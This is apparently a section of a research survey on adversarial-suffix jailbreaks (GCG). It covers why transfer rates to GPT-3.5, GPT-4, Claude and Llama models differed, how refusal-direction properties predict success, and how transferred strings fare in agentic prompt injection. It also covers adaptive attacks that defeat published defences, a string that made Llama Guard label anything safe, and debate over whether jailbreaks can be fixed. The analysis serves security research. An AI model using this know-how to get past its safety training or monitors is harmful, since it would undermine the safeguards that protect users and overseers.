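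Reported success rates on Llama-2 vary widely, even though nobody has patched the model. Zou and colleagues reported 84% on new requests with a universal suffix made directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Liao and Sun, who ran the search for twice as many steps, got 23% on 30 random requests and 39% on their harder set of 100. Meade and colleagues measured an average gain of 29.3 points, and JailbreakBench reports 3% for GCG. Some of these tests used a separate suffix for each request or a different judge, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but their range is as wide as the gap between the 2023 and later rates on GPT-3.5. The results agree closely on Vicuna-7B, where Zou and colleagues reported 98% and Liao and Sun 93%.

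Results for transfer to Llama-2 also conflict. Meade and colleagues found no transfer, whereas GUARD reports that 38.8% of its Vicuna-13B jailbreaks worked on a model it calls Llama2-7B. Saving a jailbreak for each question, using different questions or giving the model a different system message could each have contributed to the difference, but the published rates don't show which mattered.

The gap for GPT-4 is harder to attribute to the set-up. The same two reductions would lower the 2023 rate of 29.1% to about 16%, or eight successes in 50 requests, but Liao and Sun found none. If the true rate were 16%, the chance of no successes in 50 independent requests would be

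(1 − 0.16)^50 ≈ 0.0002

Wang and colleagues' suffixes also had little effect on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Including the results from Meade and colleagues and JailbreakBench, four sets of measurements show little or no transfer to GPT-4.

An unlucky search could explain a low rate on GPT-4, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 had become so much more resistant than GPT-3.5. In 2023, the better Vicuna suffix worked about equally well on the two models, whereas Liao and Sun's 140 suffixes worked on 28 of 50 requests to GPT-3.5-0125 and only one to GPT-4-0613. OpenAI may have made GPT-4 more resistant after the March version, through training or a filter. Alternatively, the 2023 suffixes may have happened to suit gpt-4-0314 unusually well, much as the suffix made with Guanaco did far better on claude-instant-1 than the Vicuna suffixes. Distinguishing these explanations would require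 testing new suffixes on gpt-4-0314, and none of the later teams reported such a test.

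## Why the rates differed so much between chatbots

The 2023 ensemble succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. PaLM-2's extra attempts make its rate hard to compare, but the GPT and Claude models each gave one reply per string, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the gaps between them. The two main explanations researchers have proposed are that the suffixes worked best on chatbots that resembled the source models, and that some kinds of refusal training were harder to overcome. Each fits some of the figures and conflicts with others. The length of one of the strings also explains part of the difference.

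### Vicuna as an imitation of ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 had such a high rate because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it roughly a distilled copy. Studies of image classifiers had found that adversarial examples transfer much better between distilled models than between models trained independently. The researchers therefore cautioned that, although the lower rates for GPT-4 and Claude 2 looked like progress in safety training, GPT-3.5 may have looked unusually weak only because Vicuna was one of the models used to create the suffixes.

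If distillation were the main cause, a suffix made on Vicuna alone should work best on GPT-3.5. The better Vicuna suffix did work far more often on GPT-3.5 (34.3%) than on claude-instant-1 (2.6%) or Claude 2 (zero). But it also worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, one more request than on GPT-3.5. Both GPT models come from OpenAI and may share much of their training data, so Vicuna might resemble OpenAI's models in general. PaLM-2 doesn't help here, because its rate with a single reply is unknown.

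The results for the suffix made with Guanaco are harder to reconcile with the distillation explanation. Guanaco was trained on conversations written by volunteers, so adding it to the search should have weakened any advantage that came from imitating ChatGPT. The rate on GPT-4 did fall, from 34.5% to 29.1%, but the rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 34.3% to 47.4%, and the rate on claude-instant-1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%. With this suffix included, the ensemble rate was slightly higher for claude-instant-1 (47.9%) than for GPT-4 (46.9%), although none of the source models imitated Claude.

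Luck may account for much of these changes. Even so, this suffix worked on more than a third of the requests to a Claude model, so a chatbot can be vulnerable to suffixes optimized on models that weren't trained to imitate it.

### Source models tuned on Claude's outputs

Zou and colleagues proposed testing their hypothesis with imitations of Claude and GPT-4, and they charted the results of part of such a test in the same paper. They optimized a suffix on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs and compared it with suffixes optimized on other models. The suffix from the Claude-tuned models had the highest average success rate across a group of black-box models.

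The distillation hypothesis predicts that the suffix would work better on Claude in particular, and an average over several targets can't show whether it did. In the main results, for example, the better Vicuna suffix succeeded on 20.6% of requests when averaged over the five commercial models, and the suffix made with Guanaco succeeded on 30.4%. The averages don't show that nearly three quarters of that increase came from claude-instant-1, or that GPT-4's rate went down. No source model had been tuned on Claude's outputs.

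The Claude-tuned models may have been better source models for every target. If they had learned firmer refusals than Vicuna, for instance, the search would have needed a stronger suffix to overcome them. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is hard to jailbreak, worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2, which gives this idea some support.

A better test would use two source models that are identical except that one is trained to imitate Claude's replies and the other ChatGPT's, and would report results for Claude and GPT-3.5 separately. If distillation explains the difference in rates, the Claude imitator's suffixes should work better on Claude than the ChatGPT imitator's do, and the reverse should hold for GPT-3.5. If one source model's suffixes worked better on both targets, the difference would need another explanation.

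### Imitation and transfer between open models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the effect of imitation on open models. They began by measuring how similar 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were to each other. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts, recorded its internal representation of each one, and listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest. Two models count as similar if they tend to place the same prompts close together:

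similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in at least one)

If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or one third. The prompts were harmless, so the measure does not directly depend on how the models refuse.

The researchers then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and collected ten replies to each. For each pair of models, they calculated how well a jailbreak's average score on one predicted its success on the other. The predictions were good for all the highly similar pairs, but ranged from good to poor for dissimilar ones. Similarity therefore seems to help transfer but not to be necessary for it, so a suffix developed on Vicuna and Guanaco could work on claude-instant-1 even if the models are dissimilar.

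The correlation could have other causes, so the team also made models more similar and checked whether transfer improved. It trained a student model on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in some of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. It did this with three pairs of models, each with a student and teacher from different families. The training made the students more similar to their teachers, and both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new attacks optimized on the students then transferred better from student to teacher.

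The student models were not trained on their teachers' answers to harmful requests. Vicuna could likewise have acquired some of ChatGPT's weaknesses from ordinary conversations about recipes or homework, even if few of those conversations contained a refusal. The experiment is the best evidence that distillation can increase transfer, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-3.5's 2023 rate came from distillation. The fixed set covers many kinds of jailbreak, not GCG suffixes in particular, and the experiment did not include any of the 2023 chatbots.

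### Refusals that imitation copies and robustness that it doesn't

Meade and colleagues attribute the resistance of some open models to preference training, but those models also differed from the vulnerable ones in many other ways. To make a closer comparison, the team fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no chat training, on user messages from ShareGPT paired with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model had the same pretraining as Llama-2-7B-Chat but learned its behavior by copying that model's replies.

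Without a suffix, the copy was almost as safe as the original. The table shows the average share of harmful replies from this copy and six other models over five sets of unsafe requests.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | preference training | 0.0% |
| Copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat | imitating the original's replies | 0.2% |
| Starling-7B beta | preference training | 1.0% |
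| Saferpaca-7B | 2,000 safety examples added to 20,000 ordinary ones | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | examples that a base model produced from written guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | imitating ChatGPT | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | imitating larger chatbots | 20.4% |

When Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes directly on the copy, they reached a high success rate within the first few steps of the search. Attacking the original was much slower and harder. The copy had learned when to refuse but lacked the original's resistance to suffixes. Saferpaca-7B and SelfAlign-7B were just as easy to break, although they refused most ordinary harmful requests.

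The team trained the copy with Llama 2's own system message, so this comparison avoids the difference in system messages that complicates the team's other comparisons. The amount of safety training may still matter more than the kind. Most ShareGPT conversations are presumably harmless, so the copy would have seen relatively few refusals, whereas Meta had trained the original specifically for safety. A fairer test of preference training would train both models on the same harmful requests and vary only the training method.

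The copy also provides a test of the distillation hypothesis, though Meade and colleagues don't present it as one. It was one of the 21 sources in their larger transfer experiment, and even the best source produced almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes made on an imitation of Llama 2 therefore had little or no effect on Llama 2 itself, although the two shared the same pretraining. This doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues' finding that imitation improves transfer, but it does mean that imitation alone was not enough to defeat a robust target.

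The main problem with preference training as an explanation is that four of the commercial models shared it, as far as is known, but had very different rates. The suffix from the four source models succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4, 37.6% to claude-instant-1 and 1.8% to Claude 2.

Combining the two explanations resolves only part of the conflict. GPT-3.5 might have been vulnerable despite its preference training because Vicuna imitated it, while no source model imitated Llama-2-7B-Chat or Claude 2. But no source model imitated claude-instant-1 either, and it was about as vulnerable as GPT-4. Its safety training could have differed in quality and amount from Claude 2's, but Anthropic has not published enough about either model's training to test this.

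### The filter, the length of the search and the length of the suffix

The apparent filter on Claude's chat site is a poor explanation for the 2.1% success rate in Zou and colleagues' results, although they thought it might have reduced their success on Claude. Their slides label the models in the results as API models, and a filter on the site could not have blocked requests sent through the API. It also could not explain why the rates for claude-instant-1 and Claude 2 differed by more than 45 percentage points.

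The filter matters more for the published Claude 2 conversation, because the word game at its start seems to have got the request past the filter. The game could have hidden the topic from the filter, made Claude 2 itself more willing to answer, or both. Sending the same messages through the API would have separated these effects, but the researchers didn't report doing so. They did not expect filters to block attacks for long, because attackers had defeated similar detectors for images by optimizing against the detector and the classifier together.

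Overfitting may also have widened the gaps. The team kept the suffix with the lowest loss, even though transfer declined in the second half of the run on Vicuna and Guanaco. Changes late in the search would presumably reduce transfer most to the models least like the source models, so an earlier suffix might have done better on Claude 2. This is speculation. Zou and colleagues said only that stopping earlier could improve the results in some cases.

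The length of the suffix explains much of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two models complied equally often with the better Vicuna suffix. GPT-3.5 complied with 71 more requests than GPT-4 when given the suffix from all four source models, and with 215 more when given the long string made by joining suffixes. GPT-3.5's much higher compliance rate in the ensemble therefore depends heavily on that string, which confused GPT-4, and is weak evidence of which model had the better safety training.

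Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on claude-instant-1 only from 37.6% to 38.4%. Zou and colleagues suggested that the two Vicuna suffixes added little to the one made with Guanaco. This fits their results, since the better Vicuna suffix had succeeded on only ten requests to claude-instant-1.

### The refusal direction

In a study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026, Ball and colleagues looked beyond similarity and training history for properties inside a model that predict when a suffix will work. They built on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which introduced the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests. That earlier paper examined only one suffix on one small model because suffixes that worked across requests and models were hard to find.

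Ball and colleagues identified three properties that are associated with successful transfer, including the suffix's push away from refusal. As before, r represents the request alone, s the request with the suffix, and v the refusal direction.

- The starting point, r · v, measures how strongly the request alone points towards refusal.
- The push is (r − s) · v.
- The sideways shift is the length of the part of s − r that lies at right angles to v. It measures how much else the suffix changes.

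The table shows how the odds of success changed when one property rose by one standard deviation, in an analysis that included all three. A value above 1 means success became more likely. The values come from converting the study's regression coefficients into odds.

| Property | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | × 0.28 | × 0.008 | × 0.25 | × 0.84 (not significant) |
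| Push | × 21 | × 32 | × 37 | × 2.9 |
| Sideways shift | × 1.3 | × 0.46 | × 0.76 | × 1.7 |

The push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the starting point mattered most. The sideways shift had a smaller effect that was positive on two models and negative on the other two, so it does not reliably indicate a good suffix. The starting point had a significant effect on three of the four models in this analysis. When the researchers considered the starting point alone, its effect was significant only on Vicuna.

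Simple arithmetic may explain why the starting point matters more in the combined analysis. The position after the suffix is

s · v = r · v − push

so for a given push, a request that starts further towards refusal also ends further towards it. If the final position is what decides whether the model refuses, the starting point should reduce success once the analysis holds the push constant, which is the pattern on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2. Ball and colleagues don't offer this interpretation themselves.

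The team also tested whether a suffix transfers better between requests with similar meanings. It did, but the effect was weak, and similarity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success. The three properties and their interactions accounted for about 69% on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2 and 49% on Vicuna, but only 19% on Llama 3.2. They therefore explain little of why Llama 3.2 was harder to jailbreak.

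The evidence is weaker for transfer between models, which is what the 2023 results concern. For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, the three properties had effects similar to those within Qwen. For suffixes made on Qwen and tried on Llama 3.2, none of the effects was statistically significant, probably because too few suffixes worked. But this second case, an attack from a weakly aligned model on a more robust one, is the closest parallel to the 2023 experiment, which used Vicuna and Guanaco as source models.

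Ball and colleagues also intervened to test whether these properties caused the attacks to succeed. Rewording requests so that they pointed less towards refusal went with slightly higher success. The correlations between the two changes were statistically significant but tiny, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. When the team made the search favour suffixes with a stronger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose at best from 1.4% to 2.1%, and giving the push too much weight lowered it. The results support a causal role for the refusal direction but don't suggest that attackers gain much by exploiting it.

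Nobody outside the companies can measure these properties in GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, because that requires access to the models' internal representations. Plausibly, the 2023 suffixes pushed GPT-3.5 far enough from refusal but didn't push Claude 2 far enough. That would describe how the two models differed, but not what in their training caused the difference.

### Transfer to models of 2025

Newer measurements suggest that the relationship between source and target models still matters. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) reported how well GCG strings optimized on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, worked on larger and more recent models. The researchers tested prompt injection, not refusals. In this kind of attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email,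 and succeeds if the agent carries it out, for example by sending a message the user never asked for.

The table gives the success rates in percent. Some strings were specific to one task, while others had to work on many.

| Target model | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
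| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The strings kept roughly a third to three quarters of their success within the Qwen family, even on models more than 50 times as large as the source, but mostly failed on models outside it. Models in one family tend to share training data and methods, so this result supports the view that suffixes transfer best between related models. It doesn't support the view that a general weakness is strong enough to let suffixes transfer from any open model to any commercial one.

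The test favoured the attack in some ways. Hofer and colleagues used only 20 combinations of tasks, chosen because the strings had already worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. Across their full set of 80, the success rate on Qwen3-4B was only 23% to 24%. Some of the success on larger Qwen models may also have come from the hidden instruction rather than the optimized text around it. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction without optimized text succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four settings and about 20% in another.

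The low rates on GPT-5 partly reflect its general resistance to prompt injection. The strongest attack in the study, which could query GPT-5 and adapt to its replies, succeeded only 4.7% of the time. A string from Qwen3-4B was therefore unlikely to succeed often, however similar the two models were. The results also can't show whether GPT-5 would refuse a harmful request with a suffix attached, since an agent can reliably ignore hidden instructions and still be open to jailbreaks, or the reverse.

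*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports high transfer rates for jailbreaks on several OpenAI models newer than those of 2023. The fact that strings from one small model failed on GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that newer commercial models generally resist transferred suffixes.

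## Whether the results show that jailbreaks cannot be fixed

The 2023 results do not show that jailbreaks cannot be fixed. Zou and colleagues raised the possibility, but they did not test any defence designed to stop their attack, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well such a defence would work. The main reasons for pessimism are the history of computer vision, a theoretical argument and attacks against later defences.

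"Fixed" can also mean four things of very different difficulty. A company might block a published string, make suffixes of this kind fail, make jailbreaks of any kind harder to find, or prevent jailbreaks altogether. By the end of 2025, companies could easily do the first and had made real but uneven progress on the second and third, but nobody had shown that the fourth was possible.

### How the claim spread

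The belief that jailbreaks cannot be fixed goes back to the project page, where Zou and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched". They added that the nature of deep learning might make such threats inevitable. They left the question open in the paper too, asking at the end whether developers could train models to resist the attacks without making them less capable.

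Most press reports kept some qualification, but they said that no one knew of a fix at the time, rather than that it was unclear whether one would ever be found. Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that companies could stop the specific suffixes but that the researchers knew of no way to prevent all such attacks. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, told WIRED that "there's no way that we know of to patch this". The WIRED headline, which the web developer Bjarnason (2023) recorded in his notes, was *A New Attack Impacts ChatGPT—and No One Knows How to Stop It*. These statements could all be true in the summer of 2023 even if someone found a fix a year later.

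The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023), where he doubted that it would "ever be possible to fully secure LLMs against this kind of attack". He presented this as his opinion, and his only argument was that companies can patch one string but infinitely many others remain.

Other writers stayed closer to the original. Willison's *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* quoted the sentence from the project page, including the words "unclear whether". TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* said the researchers were speculating about whether developers could ever patch all such flaws. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* said that fine-tuning "may not" be enough, and predicted that if it was not, the problem would last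 for decades.

Researchers outside the team drew different lessons. Somesh Jha, a professor who also worked at Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" that could make the industry rethink its safeguards. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT told WIRED that the existence of such attacks did not surprise him, but that he found their transfer to several companies' systems "extremely surprising". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton assumed that misuse would happen, and hoped that safety researchers would respond to the work by putting less effort into aligning models and more into protecting likely targets of misuse, such as social networks.

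### What happened to the numbers

Neither Metz nor WIRED gave the success rates, so their readers could not learn that the suffixes had failed on about 98% of requests to Claude 2. That failure rate was the best evidence in the paper that a company could make the attack fail. Metz wrote that anyone could use the method on "any of the leading chatbots".

Popular Science did include Claude 2, but wrongly presented the success rates as the chance that a suffix that worked on both Vicuna models would also work on a commercial model. That would mean such a suffix transfers to GPT-3.5 87.9% of the time. The better Vicuna suffix succeeded on only 34.3% of requests, and reaching 87.9% took several suffixes. The paper's overview is worded in a way that makes this mistake easy.

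*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) stated that the 2023 attack had fooled "GPT-4 and Bard with 46% and 66%" success. The 2023 team had reported the 66% rate for PaLM-2 and had given no rate for Bard, though Zifan Wang's slides had already labelled a single bar with both names. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both papers.

| Retelling | Rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Google's 66% given as | Claude 2 | On whether a fix exists |
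|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metz | none | – | no rate | no known way to prevent all such attacks |
| WIRED | none | – | no rate | no known way to patch |
| Schneier | 87.9% and 53.6% | PaLM-2 | 2.1% | probably never |
| Popular Science | 87.9% and 53.6% | PaLM-2 | 2.1% | fine-tuning may not be enough |
| Hayase and colleagues | 86% and 46% | Bard | 2%, later in the paper | – |

Bard may have been less vulnerable than the 66% figure suggests. A reader's comment under Schneier's post summarizes an article in *The Register*. According to the comment, a Google researcher said that Bard did not reproduce the paper's examples, and Kolter replied that some randomness was involved. This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and Google had been warned before publication.

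### The comparison with computer vision

The first argument for pessimism comes from image classifiers. Researchers had tried for about ten years to protect them from adversarial examples, and Kolter, who had worked on the problem himself, judged that they had made little progress. In his December talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said that defences existed but made the classifiers so much worse at their ordinary work that nobody chose to use them.

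The best of these defences is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answer to each attack. Zou and colleagues named three reasons why such methods were rarely used in practice: they need a lot of computing power, they lower accuracy on normal images, and they usually protect against only a narrowly defined kind of attack. Many other defences didn't work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that researchers regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences.

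Adversarial images often fool classifiers that the attacker never had access to, and the 2023 suffixes showed that chatbots could share this weakness. This similarity strengthens the comparison between chatbots and image classifiers. But the transfer results don't show that defences for chatbots will fail as they did for images, because the commercial models had probably received little or no training against automatically generated suffixes. Zou and colleagues observed that most safety training dealt with tricks that people write by hand.

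Text also differs from images in ways that affect defence. A typical GCG suffix is visibly odd, which gives a filter something to detect, whereas an adversarial image can look normal to a person. But an attacker on an image classifier may change the picture only slightly, while a chatbot user can write anything, so a developer who blocks every gibberish suffix still has to deal with jailbreaks written in persuasive English.

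Algorithms that need little compute also break defended image classifiers far more reliably than any person could. But for language models, Nasr and colleagues found the existing automated attacks slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune, and noted that skilled people routinely outperform them. A run of GCG with the 2023 settings takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 in all, to produce a 20-token suffix. A defence that withstands such attacks may still be weak against a clever person.

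### An unlimited supply of strings

The second argument is that blocking one string is pointless when an attacker can compute another. Besides the three searches in the paper, some direct evidence for this comes from WIRED's reporting. After OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the published exploits, Kolter sent WIRED new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said that the team had thousands. WIRED did not report how often the new strings worked, or say that they worked on Claude.

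A single rule that covers all the strings can stop an attacker who has too many for a company to block one by one. GCG almost never succeeded against the perplexity filter in JailbreakBench, for instance, whatever the exact wording of its suffixes. To get around such a filter, an attacker would need many strings that also look like ordinary text. The 2023 transfer test provides no evidence about whether attackers could find them, since its suffixes didn't have to pass any such filter.

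Kolter suggested that there might be fewer effective strings than one would expect from the number of possible ones, and that developers might be able to limit what attackers can exploit. He noted that the search chose its tokens with a good deal of randomness but repeatedly arrived at a phrase that people had already used in handwritten jailbreaks.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

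The third argument is theoretical and predates the suffix paper by three months. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without eliminating it, some prompt can bring it back. They say they prove this "within the limits of this framework", whereas Zou and colleagues called it a conjecture and considered their own results consistent with it.

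Their framework treats a language model as a mixture of two imaginary writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the model's probability for a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and the good writer, and α is the weight of the bad writer before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the odds that the bad writer is in charge:

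new odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

By Bayes' rule, if the bad writer is more likely than the good one to produce the prompt, the odds shift towards the bad writer, and the model continues accordingly.

The main assumption is that the two writers remain distinguishable. Each further sentence in the bad writer's style must raise the logarithm of P₋(s) / P₊(s) by more than some fixed amount β on average, however much text has come before. The length of prompt that brings the odds to even is then at most about

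n ≈ ln((1 − α) / α) / β

sentences. With β = 1, a value chosen for illustration, a bad writer with a weight of one in a million needs about 14 sentences, and one with a weight of one in a billion about 21. Training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would cost the attacker only seven more sentences. Wolf and colleagues also report preliminary signs that preference training makes the two writers easier to tell apart, which would raise β and shorten the prompt again.

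They extend the result to three common protections. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, but only by a finite amount. Limiting the length of each message doesn't help if the attacker can spread the prompt over several turns. Choosing the best-behaved of several replies offers no guarantee either. In experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, they measured some of the quantities in the theory and used their method to construct prompts that caused misbehaviour.

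The proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for real models. A real model may not divide into two writers who stay distinguishable at every length, and it can read only a limited amount of text. The bad writer can't do anything the model can't do, so if developers removed all the knowledge a behaviour requires, α would be zero for that behaviour and the theorem would not apply. The analysis mainly concerns models aligned by fine-tuning and prompting. It doesn't cover a provider that runs a separate monitor, bans suspicious accounts or repairs a weakness once somebody finds it.

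The suffix results give this theory little support. They show that refusal training had reduced harmful replies without eliminating them, as the theory assumes. But the theorem concerns prompts that grow longer and resemble bad behaviour, whereas the suffixes were short and mostly meaningless. The suffixes may have worked by a different mechanism, such as the push away from refusal that Ball and colleagues measured. Successes against a few models also cannot establish a claim about every possible way of training one.

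### Newer models yielded less often

Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against newer models, and acknowledged that this counted "somewhat against" the prediction that attacks would always overcome defenses. However, Vicuna's link to ChatGPT may have exaggerated the difference.

In December 2023, Kolter told his audience that "Claude 1" had become much more robust since his team tested it, and that he believed Anthropic had given it the same protection as Claude 2. In July, the ensemble had succeeded on 47.9% of requests to claude-instant-1. If Kolter was right, Anthropic had made these suffixes much less effective against an existing product within a few months.

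The low success rate did not reassure Kolter, because his team could still break Claude with a little manual work. He reasoned that a good search should do at least as well as a person, so he attributed the low rate partly to his own search. This is a fair reason not to read 2.1% as a measure of safety, but it also implies that the automated attack, the paper's main contribution, no longer worked well on one company's models.

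Later evidence gives little reason to expect newer models to be safer simply because they are more capable. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into building and testing them. If so, the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 may reflect what each company chose to work on, and it may not continue in the next generation.

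### Blocking a published string

Companies could do this within days, but it achieves little. Kolter doubted that they had done more than add a pattern match for the exact string that appeared in the press, probably because so many people were trying it. In his December talk, he demonstrated a different suffix live on ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5. He warned that it worked only about half the time, but it succeeded on the first attempt.

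Companies also don't always block jailbreaks that are already public. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, the AI Security Institute jailbroke a leading system with only ten minutes of an expert's time, because a publicly known vulnerability still worked. Once people have downloaded a model with open weights, the developer can't block jailbreaks on their copies, because it no longer controls them and users can switch off any filter that came with the model.

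### Making suffixes of this kind fail

The answer depends on whether the attacker transfers a finished suffix or adapts it to the defence. On recent models, transferred strings mostly failed in Hofer and colleagues' tests of prompt injection, but Huang and colleagues reported high transfer rates with an improved attack. Companies can evidently make the 2023 type of suffix fail, but a better search may produce suffixes that transfer.

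Defences look much weaker when the attacker adapts to them. Nasr and Carlini, who were both on the 2023 team, and their colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers chose or tuned an attack for each defence, and their success rate was above 90% against most of them. They checked the successes by hand to rule out scoring errors.

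Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that use instructions to keep a model focused on its user's task, held a fixed set of known attacks to success rates as low as 1%. An automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online competition run for the same study, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

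RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, is a closer test of suffix-style attacks. Its developers optimized a protective text for the model's prompt against known and automated attacks. A gradient-based attack, from the same family as GCG, still succeeded on 96% of requests, and an attack based on reinforcement learning succeeded on 98%. The defence stopped little beyond the attacks its developers had anticipated.

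Nasr and colleagues also examined three defences that train the model on examples of attacks, including Circuit Breakers, which Andy Zou and others proposed in 2024 as protection against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues judged none of the 12 defences in their study robust to strong adaptive attacks. This partly answers a question from the end of the 2023 paper, because the trained-in defences they tested, from 2024 and 2025, did not make models immune to modified attacks.

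These results have limits too. The team gave its attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, full access to the model, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. It also tested the defences one at a time, while a commercial provider can combine several and watch for repeated attempts. The team described current gradient-based attacks as unreliable and generally recommended other kinds. The record since 2023 therefore gives more reason to doubt individual defences than to think gibberish suffixes can't be stopped.

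### Raising the cost of any jailbreak

The best evidence of progress is the increase in the time needed to break a system. The AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak in each, meaning one that worked across many harmful requests to that system. Its experts found one in both. The first took them ten minutes using a public vulnerability, while the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required them to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to take far longer.

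Several companies had added further protections in the meantime. The institute mentions OpenAI's safety training method, Deliberative Alignment, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen, as well as greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributed. It also involves only two systems, so the factor of 40 doesn't measure how fast safeguards in general are improving.

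Seven hours is about one working day, which would deter a curious teenager but probably not a well-funded group. The attacker's effort also has to be weighed against how long the jailbreak lasts. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find requires six minutes of work per day of use if it lasts 70 days, but the full seven hours if the company fixes it after one day. A provider can therefore make attackers work more for each day of use by fixing weaknesses faster, even if its model is no harder to break.

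Progress has been uneven. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Systems also answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, and open models remained easy to attack.

Making attacks harder also makes chatbots less useful to ordinary users. Kolter said his team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a period in the autumn of 2023. The chatbot would begin an answer, then break off and decline to continue. He suspected that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with normal use, though he couldn't confirm this. He therefore saw defence as "a matter of economics" and thought it was probably not worthwhile for the chatbots of the time.

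When harmful conversations are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can interrupt many more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and that a monitor wrongly interrupts 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch at most 100 harmful ones and interrupt about 10,000 harmless ones. If the monitor acted only on a specialized subject that comes up in one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would interrupt about ten harmless ones at the same error rate. This may help explain why companies have protected biology more firmly than most other subjects. The AI Security Institute likewise suggests that misuse is easier to prevent in subjects with few legitimate uses.

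Monitors can be attacked as well. The day Meta released Llama Guard, Kolter's team ran its search against the monitor and found a string that made it label anything as safe. Meta replied that it had not designed Llama Guard to resist such attacks. The team had Llama Guard's weights, which someone attacking a commercial system normally lacks. A private monitor is harder to defeat, though Kolter expected that attackers could do so.

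He considered the investment more worthwhile when companies use language models inside larger systems that read untrusted material, such as web pages. A successful attack on such a system can do more than produce offensive or dangerous text. Matt Fredrikson, another of the 2023 authors, made a similar point to WIRED about bots that can book flights or contact people. The level of protection considered acceptable in 2023 may be far too low for an agent with access to someone's accounts.

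### Preventing every jailbreak

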